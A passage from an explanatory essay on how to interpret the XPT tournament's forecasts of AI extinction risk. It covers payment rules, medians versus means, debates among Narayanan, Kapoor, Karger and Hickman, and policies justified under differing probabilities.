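The last step helps separate shading from persuasion. If someone goes from 20% to 5% for the money and back to 20% afterwards, she was shading. If she stays at 5%, she has probably changed her mind, or at least wants to look consistent. For the questions that resolve within a year, Lehmann also suggests offering people a fair bet on the real outcome after they answer. If someone reports 5% and then bets as though she believes 20%, the 5% wasn't her honest view. The outcomes would also show whether moving toward the other group made people more accurate.

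This experiment doesn't need a huge sample, because it measures how far each person moves. If people care equally about accuracy and the prize, the formula implies that an eightfold gap should shrink to twofold, with each person moving about 0.3 powers of ten toward the other group. If the standard deviation of individual changes between rounds is half a power of ten, which is a guess, 44 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting that shift. The total of about 130 people is smaller than the XPT's, but half would have to be AI specialists, roughly twice as many as the XPT had. Detecting a shift one-third as large would take about 390 people per arm.

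The third arm matters most for the XPT because it pays forecasters for the same things the tournament did. If forecasts in that arm are as far apart as in the flat-fee arm, while those in the second arm bunch together, then paying for matching compresses disagreement but asking for two separate numbers prevents it. If forecasts in the third arm also bunch together and stay that way in the anonymous round, predicting other people probably changes what forecasters believe. If none of the arms differ, shading is probably too weak to worry about, at least for prizes of the size tested.

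## How should a policymaker read the published numbers?

A policymaker will most likely see the XPT's numbers secondhand, in a briefing paper or news story that may quote only one of them. For example, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that in one study of AI-induced extinction by 2100, "the median superforecaster's likelihood was 0.0038". This is the XPT's 0.38%. The passage leaves out the AI experts' figure of 3%, which is about eight times as high, and doesn't mention how the tournament paid people.

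Lohn isn't trying to play down the risk. The brief opens with a much larger disagreement, between "skeptics" at 0.1% and a "concerned" group at 25%. But these were the groups' median forecasts at the start of the 2023 project, and the organisers recruited the participants because they disagreed. Lohn later calls the 25% a probability of extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the question as a broader one about existential catastrophe.

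Other writers report forecasts from both superforecasters and experts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes *The Economist*, which reported each group's median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction.

Governments seem to make little use of such numbers. Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022, and *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* is the report that Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote at RAND for the Department of Homeland Security. They estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years and that a very large asteroid strikes about once in 10 million. They report that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to above 80%. In their summary, they give no number for AI and call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain". One part of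 the report is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

The British government plans with scenarios, which the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* builds from six critical uncertainties. The scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials can test a policy against each scenario without first agreeing how likely it is.

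### What a single median hides

Suppose five forecasters put the risk of AI extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 20%. The median is 0.4% and the mean is about 4.5%, roughly eleven times as high. The 20% forecast accounts for 4 of those 4.5 percentage points. If that forecaster meant to write 2%, correcting the error would cut the mean to 0.9% and leave the median unchanged.

In a more extreme case from the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one of them answered 10%. With 88 answers, that one alone raises the mean to at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median. A published mean would therefore mostly reflect that one answer, whether or not the forecaster thought about it carefully.

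The expected number of deaths is the probability of extinction times the population. If a policymaker thinks each group is equally likely to have the right probability, she should use the ordinary average of 3% and 0.38%, which is 1.69%. With eight billion people, this comes to about 135 million expected deaths. The geometric mean, 1.07%, would give only 85 million, because it underweights the possibility that the experts are right.

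A policymaker who trusts the superforecasters more than the experts still can't safely use 0.38%, the superforecasters' number, unless she is almost certain that the experts are wrong. Clancy gave the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right about extinction risk in general. The same weights give an average of 1.04% for AI, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the experts' number.

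Whether to average individual answers depends on why people disagree. If the five forecasters differ mostly because they were careless or write small numbers differently, the 20% answer is a bad measurement and the median is safer. If each has a different theory of what advanced AI will do, the 20% answer reflects a theory that may be true, and ignoring it means assuming that theory is false.

The 2023 project traced much of the disagreement between sceptics and worried participants to their general outlook, so it makes sense to treat the two groups' numbers in the XPT as rival theories. Some of the spread within each group is probably noise. Averaging the two groups' medians is therefore a reasonable compromise, though it discards the forecast of any worried superforecaster who is right.

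Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but stresses that we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. That is useful, but most of the expected loss can still come from the less likely, more dangerous worlds. In the online discussion of the paper, Bates accepts that there is also a reasonable argument for simple means.

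A single forecaster may also have to choose between a mean and a median. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her mean is about 2% and her median is 0.01%. A proper scoring rule would reward her for reporting the mean. But the XPT didn't pay for people's own forecasts of 2100, so the payments gave participants no reason to report one rather than the other.

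If organisers pay people to predict a group's median, even a perfect peer forecast won't show whether the most worried tenth of the group puts the risk of extinction at 5% or 50%. An expected-loss calculation is very sensitive to that difference.

### Are these probabilities fit for policy?

Karger thinks policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he notes that speakers at congressional hearings on AI tend to assume the risk is large enough to matter but seldom name the probability they assume. If both groups' numbers are public, a speaker can say that she is more worried than the experts, or less worried than the superforecasters, and explain why. Karger accepts that both groups may be wrong.

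People who oppose regulation rely on unstated forecasts too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how several members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued against a state AI bill because it addressed harms nobody had yet observed. Waiting to observe a harm makes sense only if it will arrive slowly enough for governments to react, which is also a forecast.

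Karger compares the XPT with surveys of inflation forecasts, which economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is too favorable to the XPT, because people can learn which inflation forecasters to trust by checking their forecasts against the rates that governments regularly publish. Still, a forecast doesn't have to be accurate to give two sides a common starting point, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

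The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people will make exactly that mistake. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic:

- She could count similar past events, as car insurers do. But nothing in the past is similar enough to AI extinction.
- She could calculate the number from a reliable model, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. But nobody has such a model of how AI and its governance will develop.
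- She could point to her own record of good judgment. But a good record on elections reveals little about her skill on an unprecedented event.

They conclude that the published figures are guesses, and that governments need better reasons before they restrict people's freedom. A state should be able to explain a policy to the people it burdens. A company that can no longer release its model would learn little of the reason from being told that the median forecast of 29 people was 3%.

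Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never reports anything below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the more accurate one scores better under logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion under Brier scoring.

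Those figures assume a rather unfavourable test, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one question in a hundred can reveal the flaw. If both forecasters answered the same questions and all the true probabilities were below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough under logarithmic scoring. That is still a lot, and someone would also have to show that skill on those rare events carries over to AI extinction, which again raises the difficulty of finding anything similar to it.

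The essay is less convincing on which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters beat specialists. But the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall on the XPT questions that have resolved, and the experts did better on AI progress.

Their criticism of reciprocal scoring also applies to only some of the XPT's numbers. They doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about AI risk, and they suspect there are easier ways to predict other forecasters than studying the question. Both are fair objections to reading a peer forecast as an estimate of the risk. But the 3% and the 0.38% are what people said they themselves believed, without being paid for it, so the lack of evidence behind those numbers is a stronger reason to distrust them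 than the payment rule.

Molly Hickman, formerly at the Forecasting Research Institute and by then at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). Hickman argues that words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely" mean very different things to different people, and that numbers make disagreements easier to see.

An unintended inconsistency in one of her examples shows this. She imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if there were a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which the person gives a 1% chance. Those numbers conflict because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate. Nobody could have spotted the conflict if the person had just said "very unlikely".

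But numbers can also be vague. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

Hickman also values forecasts for how they change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. On 11 February 2022 they put it at 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A series of extinction forecasts could similarly show that informed people were becoming more worried, but not that they were right to be. Hickman thinks identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe matters more to policymakers than the exact distribution of answers.

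The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Karger admits that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and much easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning, and they support forecasts of nearer milestones in AI. The two sides disagree about whether the extinction number adds anything once the reasoning is public. It does when a government has to compare costs, because an argument without a number can't show whether a programme is worth $1 billion or $100 billion, though a number with so little support can't show this very precisely either.

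Lohn recommends asking for more than one number. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, then in Lohn's terms the *Belief* that you will roll a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. A reasonable probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

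On Lohn's account, an estimate of 25% could come from someone with strong evidence that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or from someone with almost no evidence, who assigns 0.1% Belief to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. For the second person, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%. A policymaker would want to know which kind of forecaster gave the estimate, because research is much more likely to change the second person's mind.

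The XPT's published medians don't contain this information, and analysts can't recover it from a single probability. Asking forecasters for Belief and Plausibility wouldn't settle the dispute, because both would be personal judgments that nobody could check. A government deciding how much to spend will still act as though some probability were right.

### Policies that work under either number

A policymaker can also ask which policies would be worth their cost whichever group is right. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, so that eight billion lives are worth $8 quadrillion, and is considering a programme that would remove one-thousandth of the risk of AI extinction. The most it should pay is $8 trillion multiplied by the probability of extinction. These values are invented, and the calculation ignores future generations and every other benefit.

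| Probability used | Where it comes from | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | One in a million, a very low individual answer | $8 million |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters' median | $30 billion |
| 1.07% | Geometric mean of the two medians | $85 billion |
| 1.69% | Arithmetic mean of the two medians | $135 billion |
| 3% | AI experts' median | $240 billion |
| 20% | A very high individual answer | $1.6 trillion |

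If the programme costs $20 billion, it is worth funding under either group's median, and if it costs $300 billion, it isn't worth funding under either, so in both cases the government doesn't need to decide who is right. At $100 billion, the decision depends on which group is right and which average is used, because the programme is worth funding at 1.69% but not at 1.07%.

The least reliable number here may well be the thousandth. As a reader pointed out under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a policymaker needs to know how a policy would change the risk, and she can't learn that from a probability of doom. If experts disagreed a hundredfold about how well the programme would work, an eightfold disagreement about the risk would matter less. They may even disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk, since Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would make extinction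 more likely.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour measures that would help across a range of risk estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they recommend early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, rules for reporting accidents and more technical expertise in government. Most of these are cheap compared with the figures in the table. Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI.

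They are much more reluctant to restrict which models companies can release. They argue that competitors and freely available models catch up with the leaders within months, so a restriction gains little time unless governments keep tightening it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still want society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, at the centre of policy.

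Not every policy that *AI as Normal Technology* favors would be justified under both numbers. The essay concedes that promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay's view of the danger more broadly, including the idea that people can keep AI in check without making its goals match ours. If that criticism is right, resilience might not be enough to prevent extinction.

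Looking only for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, also introduces a bias. Another reader of their essay asked whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is *high*. In the table, justified spending is eight times as large under the experts' number as under the superforecasters'. A government that funds only what both groups would support could spend far too little if the experts are right.

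Governments could reduce this danger by preparing stronger measures without using them yet. *Radical Optionality* argues for building governments' capacity to act because transformative AI may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do. A government could train inspectors, draft emergency powers, and decide in advance which discoveries would trigger them. This works only if the warning signs appear early enough, and some XPT participants imagined AI improving itself too quickly for that.

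### Where both groups would put extra money

The XPT's organisers also asked participants how they would divide resources among different risks. Hadshar describes three questions, which the organisers put to both groups in surveys before and after the tournament:

- How would you divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk?
- How would you divide the time of 100 new researchers?
- If nobody were spending anything on preventing catastrophes, how would you divide $50 billion?

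Two groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, and AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' answer to the $50 billion question after the tournament, when they put nuclear war first and AI second.

The two groups can agree on how to divide a fixed budget despite their eightfold disagreement about the chance of extinction from AI (3% versus 0.38%), because dividing it only requires comparing AI with other risks. In both groups, the median forecast of extinction is much higher for AI than for nuclear war or engineered pathogens. The disagreement matters more for deciding how large the budget should be.

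The superforecasters' one exception also makes sense. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI risk as currently underfunded, but would give more to work on nuclear risk if neither had any funding yet.

Rankings like these are also less affected than the probabilities if a payment rule distorts people's answers. If everyone halved all their estimates, AI would still come first. But the experts may have favoured AI partly because more of them worked on it than on any other single risk, and a large share for AI doesn't show which AI projects would do any good. Money spent on an unsolvable problem is wasted, however likely the disaster. So the surveys give a policymaker decent support for moving some extra money toward AI risk, but very little guidance on how much to move or what to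 spend it on.

### Questions to ask about a published figure

The following questions should catch most misreadings of an extinction estimate, including those from future tournaments.

- *Who answered?* "Experts" may mean AI researchers, specialists in other risks or a mixture that includes economists. Ask also how many there were (29 for the XPT's 3%) and how many dropped out.
- *Which answer did the organisers pay for?* If they paid for the published number itself, ask what a forecaster would have lost by writing something else. If they paid only for peer forecasts, ask what else gave her a reason to work on her own.
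- *Against whom did they score it?* Find out whether forecasters already knew what that group believed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's medians could become an anchor for later tournaments, with forecasters making only small adjustments to them. A narrower range in 2027 than in 2022 might then reflect the fame of the 2022 numbers.
- *How wide was the spread?* Ask at least for the middle half of the answers. For AI extinction by 2100, it ran from 0.25% to 12% among the AI experts, and from almost zero to 1% among the superforecasters.
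- *How did analysts combine the answers?* Ask for both the mean and the median, and for the unweighted figure if analysts gave extra weight to people who predicted others well.
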